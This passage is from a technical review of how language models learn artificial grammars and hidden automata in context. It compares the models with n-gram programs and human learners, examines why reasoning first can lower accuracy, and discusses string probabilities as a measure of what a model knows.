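| Common ending, opening ignored | 84.7 | – |
| Random ending, or always the commoner label | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
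| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 83.7 |
| Best open-weight model on each task | 79.5 | 88.7 |

Every language model scored below the 4-gram program on both tasks. On the completion task, the models also scored below the program that ignores the opening, although Claude's score was too close to that program's for the difference to mean much.

That program does well because many three-state automata have what Gupta and colleagues call resets, sequences of letters that lead to the same state from any state. If the letter c always leads to an accepting state, for instance, a learner can complete any opening correctly by adding c. Completion is therefore a weaker test of whether a learner has inferred the automaton than it appears. But resets also make the models' scores look worse, since a fairly crude method would have improved them.

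### What happened when the models knew about the automaton

Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that reveal what kind of rule is at work. One explains what a finite-state machine is and says that a three-state machine produced the labels. Another avoids technical terms and describes a house with three rooms, whose walls are red or green. Each room has three portals that always lead to the same places, and the model has to predict the colour of the last room. Both prompts leave space for reasoning. The results on the label task were:

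| Model | Answer at once | Reasoning, no hint | Reasoning, told of the automaton | Rooms and portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| o3-mini | 72.8 | 74.7 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 82.6 |

With the hint, GPT-5 did better than the 6-gram program and as well as exhaustive search. It scored 83.6 per cent with the request to reason alone, so that request does not explain the gain. Telling it only that a consistent grammar had produced the sequence raised its score to just 85.2 per cent.

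Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack the ability to generalise to entirely novel language problems seems too strong. Given a hint about the type of rule, GPT-5 could work out an unfamiliar automaton from 29 labelled letters, or at least predict as well as if it had. Without the hint, it either did not look for an automaton or did not find the right one. The counting programs also had help, because a programmer had decided in advance that they should match the latest symbols. With the plain prompt for the label task, models were asked only for the next element of a sequence and were not told what the 0s and 1s meant. Models therefore do worse than n-gram counting when the prompt gives no information about the type of rule, but this is no longer true of GPT-5 on the label task when the prompt includes that information.

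On completion, the same hint lowered GPT-5's score from 77.9 to 66.0 per cent. The wording may be the cause, because the printed prompt calls for adding "up to n characters" without defining n, while the plain prompt gives a range of one to five. GPT-5 also did poorly (68.9 per cent) with another prompt that leaves n undefined. The rooms prompt, which states the limit of five, raised its score to 87.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that score runs from 83.1 to 91.5, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was still worse than the 5-gram program.

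Without a hint, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on labels by about 16 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 13. This left GPT-4o slightly below the 68.9 per cent that a program gets by always giving the more common label. In the experiment by Liu, Geng and colleagues, reasoning also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so the effect on a given model depends on the task.

Gupta and colleagues split Claude's results on the arithmetic automaton, using the rooms prompt, into two groups. In five ninths of cases, the previous label and the last letter determine the answer, because an a never changes the label and a b or c after a 1 always leads to 0. Claude got 93.5 per cent of these right, and the 6-gram program got 97.3 per cent. On the remaining cases, Claude scored 43.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and the program scored 60.7 per cent.

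Claude's written reasoning fits this pattern. In a sample of 60 answers, it usually noticed that *a* changes nothing. It reported patterns that repeat every two steps in 23 answers and every three steps in only 8, although the prompt specified three rooms. It never recognised the arithmetic. Claude therefore found about as much in its reasoning as a 3-gram program would, and its correct answers came mostly from the cases where that is enough.

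### Sample sizes and tokens

Because of the cost, Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude and o3-mini on only 30 automata in most conditions, with 30 problems for each. They tested each open-weight model on 1,000 automata. GPT-5's 900 answers are less informative than 900 independent answers would be, because some automata are much easier than others and problems from the same automaton tend to go well or badly together. On completion, GPT-5 scored 77.9 per cent (confidence interval 71.6 to 84.0) and Claude scored 82.8 per cent (77.5 to 87.5). These data can't settle which of the two is better, but they are sufficient for the comparison with the 4-, 5- and 6-gram programs, whose lead over every model in the main comparison was statistically significant.

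Tokenization may make the comparison unfair. A counting program works on single letters, but a language model's tokens can contain several, so a string like cbcbabbcca could reach the model as three or four tokens whose boundaries are unrelated to the automaton. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the completion task with commas and spaces between the letters. All 21 models that gave usable answers did worse. GPT-4o fell from 72.1 to 66.8 per cent, and most open-weight models fell to between 54 and 62 per cent, not far above the score for a random ending.

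The commas did not help, but they also made the prompt longer and stranger, so this result doesn't rule out tokenization as a problem. The label task is better evidence that tokenization wasn't the problem, because its plain prompt already separates every letter and label with a comma, and the models still scored below the 4-gram program. Gupta and colleagues also asked models whether single strings matched a short pattern given in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude, o3-mini and GPT-5 were right on all 100 strings, so they can read letter strings when told what to check.

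The choice of symbols can still matter. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open-weight models strings from more complex artificial grammars. How well a model learned from its prompt depended on which tokens the strings used, even when the rules stayed the same. The choice of tokens made little difference when the researchers trained the models on the strings instead. A score on strings of a, b and c might therefore change with other letters, and so might a score on the consonant strings of the usual artificial grammar task.

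### Longer and noisier sequences

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. They gave open-weight Qwen and Llama models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. They tested 234 settings and averaged over 4,096 sequences for each. The language models predicted the next symbol better than programs that count runs of one to four symbols, and in many settings they came close to the accuracy of an algorithm that knows the true probabilities. They did less well when the process was very random or its hidden state changed slowly.

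The length of the sequences probably explains part of the disagreement. Dai and colleagues used sequences of up to 2,048 symbols, while the label task of Gupta and colleagues has 59. When Gupta and colleagues gave one open-weight model, Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B, 600 labelled letters instead of 30, it overtook the 4-gram and 5-gram programs and roughly matched the 6-gram program, though a 7-gram program did better. On the completion task, more examples also helped the model, but it stayed below the 4-gram program.

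Randomness probably matters as well. In an automaton, the state and the letter determine the next label, so one long match with an earlier stretch is often enough to get the answer right. In a hidden Markov model, the same stretch can have different continuations. A program needs many matches to estimate their probabilities, and long stretches seldom recur often enough to provide them. Dai and colleagues found that 2-gram counts did best among their counting programs and that 3-gram counts needed more data. A language model that combines evidence from stretches of several lengths would have an advantage here that it lacks in a short, deterministic sequence.

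Good predictions are not enough to identify the method a model uses. Researchers had found n-gram heads in small transformers trained on automata, so large pretrained models might have something similar. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of 12 open-weight models with those of several algorithms in 75 settings. Each visible symbol corresponded to one fixed token, so letters could not be merged. No algorithm matched the models in every setting and at every length, but two families of n-gram predictors and a more elaborate statistical method each came close in some cases.

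The researchers then changed the models' internal activations to see which information affected the predictions. The models seemed to rely on different representations for different kinds of sequence. Some information that a probe could read from the earlier layers had no effect on the predictions, because the later layers bypassed it. Finding n-gram information inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it to predict.

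### Learning from feedback on the strings people saw

None of these comparisons includes people. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Xiaomeng Ma and Qihui Xu gave GPT-4o and o3-mini three experiments that psychologists had already run with people. One used finite-state grammars A and B, each of which Alamia and colleagues had taught to 15 people.

The prompt introduced the task as a game with an artificial language, listed the language's letters, stated that half of the strings would be grammatical, and asked the model to use the feedback to improve its guesses. The model then judged one string at a time with "yes" or "no" and was told after each answer whether it was right. It judged 120 strings in six blocks of 20, while people had judged 480. Each block contained ten grammatical strings and ten ungrammatical ones, which the researchers made by changing one letter in each grammatical string.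 Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times on each grammar to match the number of people.

Both models became more accurate from block to block and did better on the simpler grammar A than on B, as people had. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than o3-mini. The models then answered seven questions about the grammar, such as which letters tend to come first or which ones follow XT, and again did better on grammar A. Ma and Xu conclude that both models closely mirrored human learning and suggest that people and language models may share basic mechanisms for learning sequences.

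A program that accepts a string only if every letter pair in it has already occurred in a string marked as grammatical would produce the same pattern. Suppose the test strings are TPPXS and VPPXM, which are grammatical, and TPMXS and VPSXM, which are not. Before any feedback, the program rejects all four and scores 50 per cent. After feedback on TXS, TPXS, VXM and VPXM, it still rejects TPPXS and VPPXM because the pair PP has not yet occurred. Feedback on TPPPXS supplies that pair, and the score jumps to 100 per cent. With more strings and more pairs, the jump becomes a gradual rise, and a grammar with more permitted pairs takes longer to learn. Almost any learner that works at all should improve with more strings and do better on the simpler grammar. In the original study, both feedforward and recurrent networks improved with more strings, although they process strings in different ways.

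The design of the blocks also allows a shortcut. Every ungrammatical string has a grammatical counterpart in the same block, so a learner could guess on the first of the two and use the feedback to answer correctly on the second. It would score about 75 per cent without knowing anything about the grammar. There is no evidence that the models did this, but a rising score can't rule it out.

Ma and Xu also compare only average accuracy over time, whereas Dienes compared accuracy on individual strings. The models and people in Ma and Xu's comparison could therefore have made their mistakes on entirely different strings.

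### Fifteen runs and fifteen people

Ma and Xu generated three sets of strings for each grammar and ran GPT-4o five times on each set. They set its temperature to zero, which makes it answer in almost the same way every time. The 15 runs are therefore closer to three observations than to fifteen, and a statistical test that treats them as separate learners will make the evidence look stronger than it is. A result that holds across 15 people probably holds for other people too, because people differ in memory, attention and strategy. The GPT-4o runs all used the same weights, so they don't show how other models would do. The o3-mini runs may have varied more, but they don't show this either.

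It is also doubtful that the learning was implicit. The models were told in the first message that some strings were grammatical and others were not, and the task encouraged them to guess the rule and revise the guess after each mistake. The procedure is closer to Bruner's concept-learning experiments than to Reber's task.

Language models can learn in this way when prompted to. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models write a pattern to fit a set of labelled strings. A program compared this pattern with the correct one and returned strings that only one of the two matched, and the model then revised its pattern. On the hardest problems, success rose from 3.2 to 38.1 per cent in one collection and from 38.9 to 74.1 per cent in another. The models also reflected on their earlier reasoning and repaired faulty patterns,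 so feedback does not account for the whole gain.

Ma and Xu's experiment encourages deliberate hypothesis testing, so it is poorly suited to showing that learning was implicit. This doesn't establish that the models tested hypotheses. GPT-4o could reply only with "yes" or "no" and wrote no hypotheses down, while o3-mini reasons before it answers. The seven questions don't show that learning was implicit either, because Alamia and colleagues had used them to measure explicit knowledge. Ma and Xu call the same thing implicit knowledge.

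### Phrase order and plural endings

Another of the three experiments, from a 1988 study by Valian and Coulson, gave no feedback, and the models behaved very differently from people. Each sentence has two phrases, each made of a short marker word followed by a content word. In one version, the marker *alt* goes with six content words, including *deech*, and *erd* goes with six others, including *hift*. "Alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are grammatical, but "alt hift erd deech" is not, because both markers are paired with the wrong content words. Another version had more markers and fewer content words, so each marker occurred less often.

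People and models studied 24 grammatical sentences and then judged 96 others in four rounds. People almost never accepted a sentence with its words in the wrong order, but they often accepted one with the wrong pairings. They improved over the rounds, especially in the version with frequent markers, where their average fell from 6.5 mistakes in the first round to 2.1 in the last.

Ma and Xu found no such improvement in either model, and the frequency of the markers made no difference. Neither model accepted ungrammatical sentences. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the grammatical ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. GPT-4o therefore made about 19 mistakes in 96 sentences, a total similar to that of people, who averaged 15.8 with frequent markers and 24.3 with less frequent ones. But people mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences, while GPT-4o erred only by rejecting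 grammatical ones.

When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini how it had judged the sentences, it answered in many runs that it had compared them with the examples it had been given. In one run, it wrote that a correct sentence "must match one of the examples" and that it had counted any reordering as a deviation. In another, it wrote that it had relied on an overall impression and had not derived a precise set of rules.

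The first description fits the answers well. The vocabulary allows exactly 72 grammatical sentences. The 24 studied sentences and the 48 grammatical test sentences also add up to 72, so the test sentences were probably all new. Anyone who accepted only exact matches would therefore reject every test sentence and score 50 per cent. Exact matching is much stricter than the exemplar account of human learning, which requires only resemblance. It also seems to be a choice of strategy more than an inability to learn the pattern, because o3-mini, when asked, could correct almost all of the ungrammatical sentences by referring back to the examples.

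When asked about the patterns, GPT-4o could tell markers from content words and partly described their order, but it never worked out which markers go with which content words, and it failed to correct sentences with the wrong pairings. Yet it had rejected all of those sentences in the test while accepting more than half of the grammatical ones, so the pairings must have affected its judgements. In a person, psychologists might well count this as implicit knowledge, which the learner can use but not state. Word pairs are enough to explain the judgements, because each permitted pair of marker and content word occurred four times on average in the 24 sentences, and a pair such as "alt hift" never did. Ma and Xu interpret the same results as a rigid strategy and contrast them with human learning.

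In the remaining experiment, adults and models studied invented nouns, some with a regular plural ending and the rest with irregular ones, and then gave plurals for new nouns. When five of the nine studied nouns were regular, o3-mini used the regular ending 76 per cent of the time, adults 65 per cent and GPT-4o 42 per cent. When only three were regular, o3-mini used it 57 per cent of the time, adults 52 per cent and GPT-4o 5 per cent.

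So o3-mini resembled adults with plurals but not with phrases, and GPT-4o made as many mistakes with phrases as people did, but of the opposite kind. Ma and Xu infer that how closely a model resembles people depends on the area of language. But they tested only two models, and their three experiments differed in instructions, feedback and type of answer, so the resemblance could just as well depend on the procedure. The finite-state experiment, where both models most closely resembled people, was also the only one with feedback.

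### Producing new patterns

In most artificial grammar experiments, people judge strings that someone else has made. In Vienna, Košmrlj, Thoma and Mueller (2025), in *Artificial Grammar Learning*, plan to have about 60 adults produce new strings and to compare their performance with that of language models. The patterns can have two levels. In "du-ba-ba, lo-mo-mo, za-vu-za", the first two groups repeat their second syllable and the last group repeats its first, so the groups follow the pattern "same, same, different". A learner would have to make up new syllables that follow the pattern at both levels. In a pilot study, people did better than the models, but the published abstract gives no scores and does not name the models.

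## Why reasoning first can lower accuracy

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when it reasoned before classifying strings from random grammars. Researchers have offered three explanations for such drops. Some patterns may be hard to put into words, the reasoning may put too much text between the examples and the answer, or the model may arrive at a wrong rule while reasoning and then follow it. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about grammar strings.

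### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Liu and colleagues take their explanation from psychology. People who describe a face are later worse at recognising it, apparently because words capture little of what distinguishes one face from another. Liu and colleagues argue that language is also poorly suited to complex grammars and to patterns with arbitrary exceptions, and that language models probably share this limitation.

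Their face experiment only partly supports the idea. A model saw an image of a person and had to find the same person among five further images, all of which fitted the same description of age, sex, race, eyes and hair. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, and GPT-4o fell from 64 to 51 per cent. In an easier version, the five faces had different descriptions, so a phrase like "old man with grey hair" could have identified the right one. Reasoning should have done less harm here if words were the problem, but GPT-4o fell further, from 61 to 32 per cent.

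*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) also reports losses on visual tasks, including an average drop of 4.8 points on counting objects, though a count is easy to put into words.

The experiment on categories with exceptions also fits the explanation poorly. Models had to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature gave the right class for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate was unique to each vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get the whole list right when it answered directly. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it tended to get stuck at eight out of ten, the score for following the feature that usually works. Matching licence plates is the better method, and it is easy to put into words. When the prompt firmly told models to use it, they did as well with reasoning as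 without.

Similarly, a model could probably do well on the grammar strings by rejecting those with unfamiliar letter pairs, without describing the grammar.

### A comparison on nine other tasks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine sets of problems whose rules can all be written down. Each prompt shows a few example inputs with their outputs, then a new input. In one set, the inputs are lists of numbers and the rule is to keep whatever follows the first zero, so [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22] and [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]. Other sets use symbol grids or commands in invented words.

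The nine tasks resemble artificial grammar learning in that the model has to pick up an unstated pattern from examples in its prompt. None of them is a Reber task, however, because in a Reber task the study strings have no outputs and the learner only has to judge whether a new string belongs with them.

Direct answering scored 5.1 points higher than chain-of-thought on average, and did better in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and problem set. Tree-of-thought scored 9.6 points below direct answering. On two problem sets where the number of examples could vary, the gap between direct answering and chain-of-thought grew as the prompt included more examples.

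The difficulty of describing a pattern in words can't fully explain why reasoning first lowers accuracy. It would explain why the average loss was larger on grids and other symbols, at about six points, than on text, at four. But models also lost 5.8 points on the number lists, where a rule can be as short as the one about the first zero.

GPT-4o lost about five points on average across the nine sets, or 14 per cent of its correct answers. On the grammar strings, it lost more than 60 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Whatever caused the losses on the nine sets would need to have a considerably stronger effect on grammar strings to explain the drop there.

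### Text between the examples and the answer

To test whether distance matters, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down to one from a number between 50 and 400, before answering. This filler put 150 to 1,200 tokens between the examples and the answer, compared with 150 to 500 for typical reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. But on two of the sets, models did better with filler than with real reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must also have lowered accuracy.

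Zheng and colleagues also collected each model's reasoning, removed the final conclusion and put the rest before the examples, so that the answer again came straight after the examples and the new input. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought but still lower than with direct answering. They conclude that the distance between the examples and the answer is only one cause of the loss.

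This seems right, although neither test isolates the effect of distance. Reciting a sonnet is a second task and might interfere for that reason. Moving the reasoning to the front puts the examples after any wrong rule, where they can contradict it, and the model's own conclusion no longer comes immediately before its answer. The model might therefore rely less on a wrong rule even if the number of tokens between the reasoning and the answer made no difference.

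Reasoning could also lower accuracy on letter strings by adding new letters and letter pairs to the text, such as GPT-4o's faulty list of the letters allowed in each position. An attention head that matches letters could attend to these as well as to the study strings. Sonnets would not reveal this effect, and nobody seems to have tested for it.

### Wrong rules

Zheng and colleagues also tested finding a rule separately from applying it, using the number lists and a set of invented commands. Models had to state the rule behind the examples in one test, and apply the correct rule to a new input in the other, where they were given the rule. On both sets, they were worse at finding rules than at applying them. They passed both tests on only 5.3 per cent of the command problems, yet ordinary chain-of-thought solved 16.7 per cent. So about two thirds of the right answers came on problems where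 the models had failed at least one of the tests.

In one example, Llama 3.1 405B had to apply the rule about the first zero to 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. It wrote that the rule picks out numbers that follow a larger number and produced a program to do this. The program would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40. The model still answered 53, 40, 93, which is correct but does not follow from its stated rule.

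Zheng and colleagues infer that an answer given after reasoning draws on both the written rule and the unwritten process that produces direct answers. Among correct answers given after reasoning on number lists, cases with a wrong stated rule and a correct direct answer were 7.5 times as common as cases with a correct stated rule and a wrong direct answer. For the commands, the ratio was 3.6. These ratios probably exaggerate the importance of the unwritten process, because a correct direct answer may only mean that the problem was easy, and models that seldom state the right rule have few chances to benefit from it.

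Models can thus ignore a wrong rule, but they often don't. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that irrelevant, incorrect and misleading thoughts each lowered accuracy when researchers inserted them into the reasoning of several models. In 28 of 30 failures after an irrelevant thought, the model continued that line of thought and never returned to the question. GPT-4o's false statement that all the study strings had seven letters seems to have had a similar effect, although GPT-4o produced that statement itself.

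### Hidden rules in four games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to work out the rules of altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack from a short record of play, typically 10 to 12 moves in chess. Some rules were close to the normal ones, and others were special, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each rule a model stated matched the real one.

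Most models got more than 90 per cent of the normal rules right. On the special rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25 per cent.

The models also differed in size and training, which weakens the comparison. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in this study has 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning itself is better evidence. When annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models, the most common type in every game was inappropriate arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers. It accounted for 40 to 61 per cent of failures. In other failures, the models invented a rule that nothing in the record supported, or generalised from a few examples without checking the rest.

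Jin and colleagues also describe mathematically how mistakes could build up. Let e be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth. Each step of reasoning changes it as follows:

eₖ = (1 − γαₖ)eₖ₋₁ + γεₖ

Here γ is how far a step moves the belief, αₖ (from −1 to 1) is how well step k is aimed at the right question, and εₖ is random error in the answer to that question. If γ is 0.3 and there is no random error, a perfectly aimed step (α = 1) reduces the distance by 30 per cent, while a misdirected step with α = −0.5 increases it by 15 per cent.

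From this, Jin and colleagues derive a best number of steps. The expected squared error falls until that point and rises afterwards. The later rise comes from an additional term for variation in α, which they assume grows with the number of steps. Without that term, suppose every step has the same γ, the same average aim and the same amount of random error, independent of the other steps. Each step then multiplies the expected squared error by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the error either keeps falling or keeps rising.

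Persisting with a wrong rule would also produce the curve. Suppose that α is 1 throughout in 80 per cent of attempts and −0.5 throughout in the rest. If the squared error starts at 1, its average after each of the first four steps is 0.66, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.66, and after six steps it is above 1. The average is lowest after two steps, although most attempts would benefit from more. The average then rises because the error keeps growing in the minority of attempts that started in the wrong direction.

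Accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). But this pattern doesn't show that wrong steps cause the fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes failures in long reasoning to limited attention capacity, which is closer to the explanation based on distance.

### Where reasoning does no harm

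Reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy when a model has to learn from examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drop on grammar strings, and GPT-5 became much better at predicting the labels of a hidden automaton once the prompt explained what kind of rule to look for. In most of the four games, reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models once Jin and colleagues gave them a template for breaking up the task, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. These results count against the idea that reasoning in words is unsuitable, at least for these rules, and suggest that models often reason badly because they look for the wrong kind of rule.

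A length limit alone is probably not enough, since GPT-4o did badly on grammar strings under the same limit of 1,000 tokens. Advice on what to look for isn't always enough either, since telling GPT-4o to use letter pairs raised its accuracy by only about six points.

Training a model to reason may work better than asking an ordinary model to do it. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed from the same base model as V3, on three of their nine sets. Their results allow a comparison that they don't draw themselves:

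| | Grids | Sentences | Symbol puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, direct answering | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| V3, chain-of-thought | 15.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| R1, trained to reason | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

V3 lost half its accuracy when it had to reason, while R1 lost none on average. Zheng and colleagues rightly stress that reasoning models used about 40 times as many tokens in their answers and gained little or nothing over direct answering. But R1 also did twice as well as V3 with chain-of-thought, even though its longer reasoning put the examples much further from the answer. If distance alone explained the loss, R1 would have done worse than V3.

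One possible reason is that models trained to reason check more of what they write. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that these models tested hypotheses in 22 to 52 per cent of their responses, compared with 4 to 18 per cent for similar models without this training, though these figures don't measure how well the models tested them.

Other tests on newer reasoning models give mixed results. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-5 had to infer altered rules of arithmetic and improved steadily with up to about 32 examples, while two small models without reasoning learned nothing from the examples. The difference in model size could explain the gap. *CL-bench* (2026) varied how much GPT 5.1 reasoned and found that more reasoning generally made it slightly better at learning from material in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026),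 the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL only matched the ordinary version at learning from examples with images.

*SyntaxBench* found in October 2026 that reasoning first lowered one model's accuracy on letter strings. It suggests another cause, that reasoning makes the format of answers less consistent. This could matter when a program requires an exact match, but less when the answer is "Yes" or "No". None of these tests uses a hidden grammar, so they do not show which explanation, if any, applies to grammar strings in current models.

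### From letter strings to social bias

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones extend the finding about grammars to stereotypes. They assume that artificial grammar tasks and learning word meanings both rely on picking up which things occur together, and that implicit processes give more accurate answers on grammar tasks than explicit ones. If reasoning moves a model from implicit to explicit processing, it should lower accuracy on grammar strings and weaken stereotyped associations that the model would avoid if asked directly.

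The second assumption is doubtful for people, because in Dienes and Scott's first experiment answers based on rules or memory were more accurate than the others. For models, it rests on Liu and colleagues' results, which show that reasoning lowered accuracy but do not show that it replaced an implicit process.

Apsel and Jones gave models lists of words and had them attach one of two names or labels to each. In one test, for example, the words concern careers and family, and the names are Ben and Julia. The bias score is the share of career words that go to Ben plus the share of family words that go to Julia, minus 1. If each share is five out of seven, the score is 0.43. A score of zero means no bias. They ran 15 such tests 50 times each and found these averages:

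| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the most informative because reasoning could be switched on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Claude's bias fell by more than two thirds.

A second experiment used words without social content. "Cause" is neutral in itself but tends to occur with words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" tends to occur with "peace" and "health". The models rated such words as neutral when asked, but still tended to attach "restore" to pleasant words and "cause" to unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this. Apsel and Jones conclude that reasoning does not generally stop models from relying on statistical associations, and suggest that it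 may instead bring out values that developers had trained into some of the models.

This weakens the parallel with grammar strings that motivated the study, but it doesn't settle why models lose accuracy on grammar strings. Models learn word associations in training, whereas the study strings are in the prompt. A test with no examples in the prompt can't show whether distance from the examples matters.

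### An experiment with grammar strings

An experimenter could separate the explanations by controlling the text between the study strings and the answer. For example, the study strings could be the six from the example grammar (TXS, TPXS, TPPPXS, VXM, VPXM and VPPPXM), and the test items could be TPPXS, VPPXM, TPPPPXS and VPPPPXM, plus the same four strings with their endings exchanged. The model would first answer directly and then answer after reasoning, to check that reasoning lowers its accuracy.

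In one further condition, the model would write filler as long as its own reasoning. In another, it would reason as usual and then see the study strings and the test item again before answering. A third condition would replace the reasoning with one false sentence: "No string contains exactly two Ps." This rule fits all six study strings but wrongly excludes TPPXS and VPPXM. The sentence is short, so the added distance between the study strings and the answer could hardly matter. A model that follows the rule should start rejecting those two strings while still accepting TPPPPXS and VPPPPXM.

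The last condition would supply a correct description in words. The example grammar is too easy to describe for this. A grammar like Liu and colleagues' would be better, as a full description of its arrows takes several lines. The explanations predict the following, compared with direct answering:

| Text before the answer | Words suit the pattern badly | Distance does the harm | Wrong rules do the harm |
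|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | no drop | drop | no drop |
| Reasoning, then the strings again | drop | no drop | drop |
| One false sentence | no clear prediction | no drop | errors only where the sentence is wrong |
| Correct description | drop | no drop | no drop |

A model might also state a wrong rule because the right one is hard to express. Giving the model the correct description would then remove the drop in accuracy, even though difficulty expressing the rule had contributed to it. To check for this, the experimenter could compare an easily described grammar with one that is hard to describe, choosing two that the model handles equally well when it answers directly. If difficulty expressing the rule contributes to the drop, reasoning should lower accuracy more on the grammar that is hard to describe.

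The experimenter should also count replies with no final answer separately from wrong answers, because none of the three explanations covers them. In Liu and colleagues' apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42 to 6 per cent on one set of choices, partly because the model often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

More than one explanation may be right, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. If a model loses 23 points of accuracy when it reasons first and 5 when it writes filler, distance from the study strings probably accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Showing the strings again after the reasoning should then recover roughly 5 points.

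## Judgements, string probabilities and stated rules as measures of what a model knows

GPT-4o's score of 87.5 per cent on random grammars comes from its answers to yes-or-no questions. A model may have learned the pattern but still answer such questions badly, and one that answers them well may describe the pattern wrongly. To find out what a model has learned, researchers can also calculate the probability it assigns to a string that follows the study strings, train a classifier on its internal activations, or ask it for the rule and check the rule against its answers.

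### Asking for a yes or no

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that prompted judgements systematically underestimate what models know about grammar. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model has to know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions. A model trained on text without that word would have learned just as much about sentence structure but could not answer the question.

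In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on all the English items of two sentence types. For a third type, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", they matched on 83 per cent of English items and 29 per cent of Norwegian ones. The ratings alone can't show whether GPT-4 knew less about the Norwegian sentences or used the scale differently for them.

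The word "grammatical" is less of a problem with artificial grammars, because the prompt can ask whether a string follows the same rules as the others. A bigger problem is that a model can be biased toward answering yes or no. In the phrase-order experiment, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence. It may still have given the grammatical sentences a higher probability than the ungrammatical ones, but its answers would not reveal this.

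### The probability of a string

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, one after another. Researchers usually add up the logarithms instead:

log P(s) = Σₙ log p(wₙ | E, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the letters of the string s, and E is the prompt containing the study strings. The experimenter places TPPXS after the study strings and reads off the probabilities without asking the model a question, then does the same with TPPXM.

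TPPXS and TPPXM share their first four letters, so their probabilities differ only in the last term. If the model gives S a probability of 0.9 after TPPX and M a probability of 0.05, TPPXS is 18 times as probable as TPPXM. A 3-gram program would score the two strings equally. The experimenter also has to compare VPPXM with VPPXS, because a model that always gives S 0.6 and M 0.3 after an X will rank the first pair correctly and the second wrongly, scoring 50 per cent.

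This calculation assumes that every token is a single letter. If XS is one token but XM is two, the terms before the last letter no longer cancel. Spaces between the letters would usually prevent this, but separators made models worse at completing strings in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

Strings of different lengths are harder to compare, because each additional letter lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model has learned the example grammar almost perfectly, so that it gives equal probability to the two options wherever the grammar allows a choice, and only 1 per cent to the wrong last letter. The ungrammatical string TXM then has a probability of ½ × ½ × 0.01 = 0.0025. The grammatical string TPPPPPPPXS, with seven Ps, has a lower probability of (½)⁹ × 0.99 = 0.0019. Hu and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable when strings can be of any length, because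 if a model gives some ungrammatical string any probability at all, infinitely many grammatical strings must have a lower probability.

A string's probability also has to include the end of the string as a symbol. Otherwise TPPX can never be less probable than TPPXS, because TPPXS begins with TPPX.

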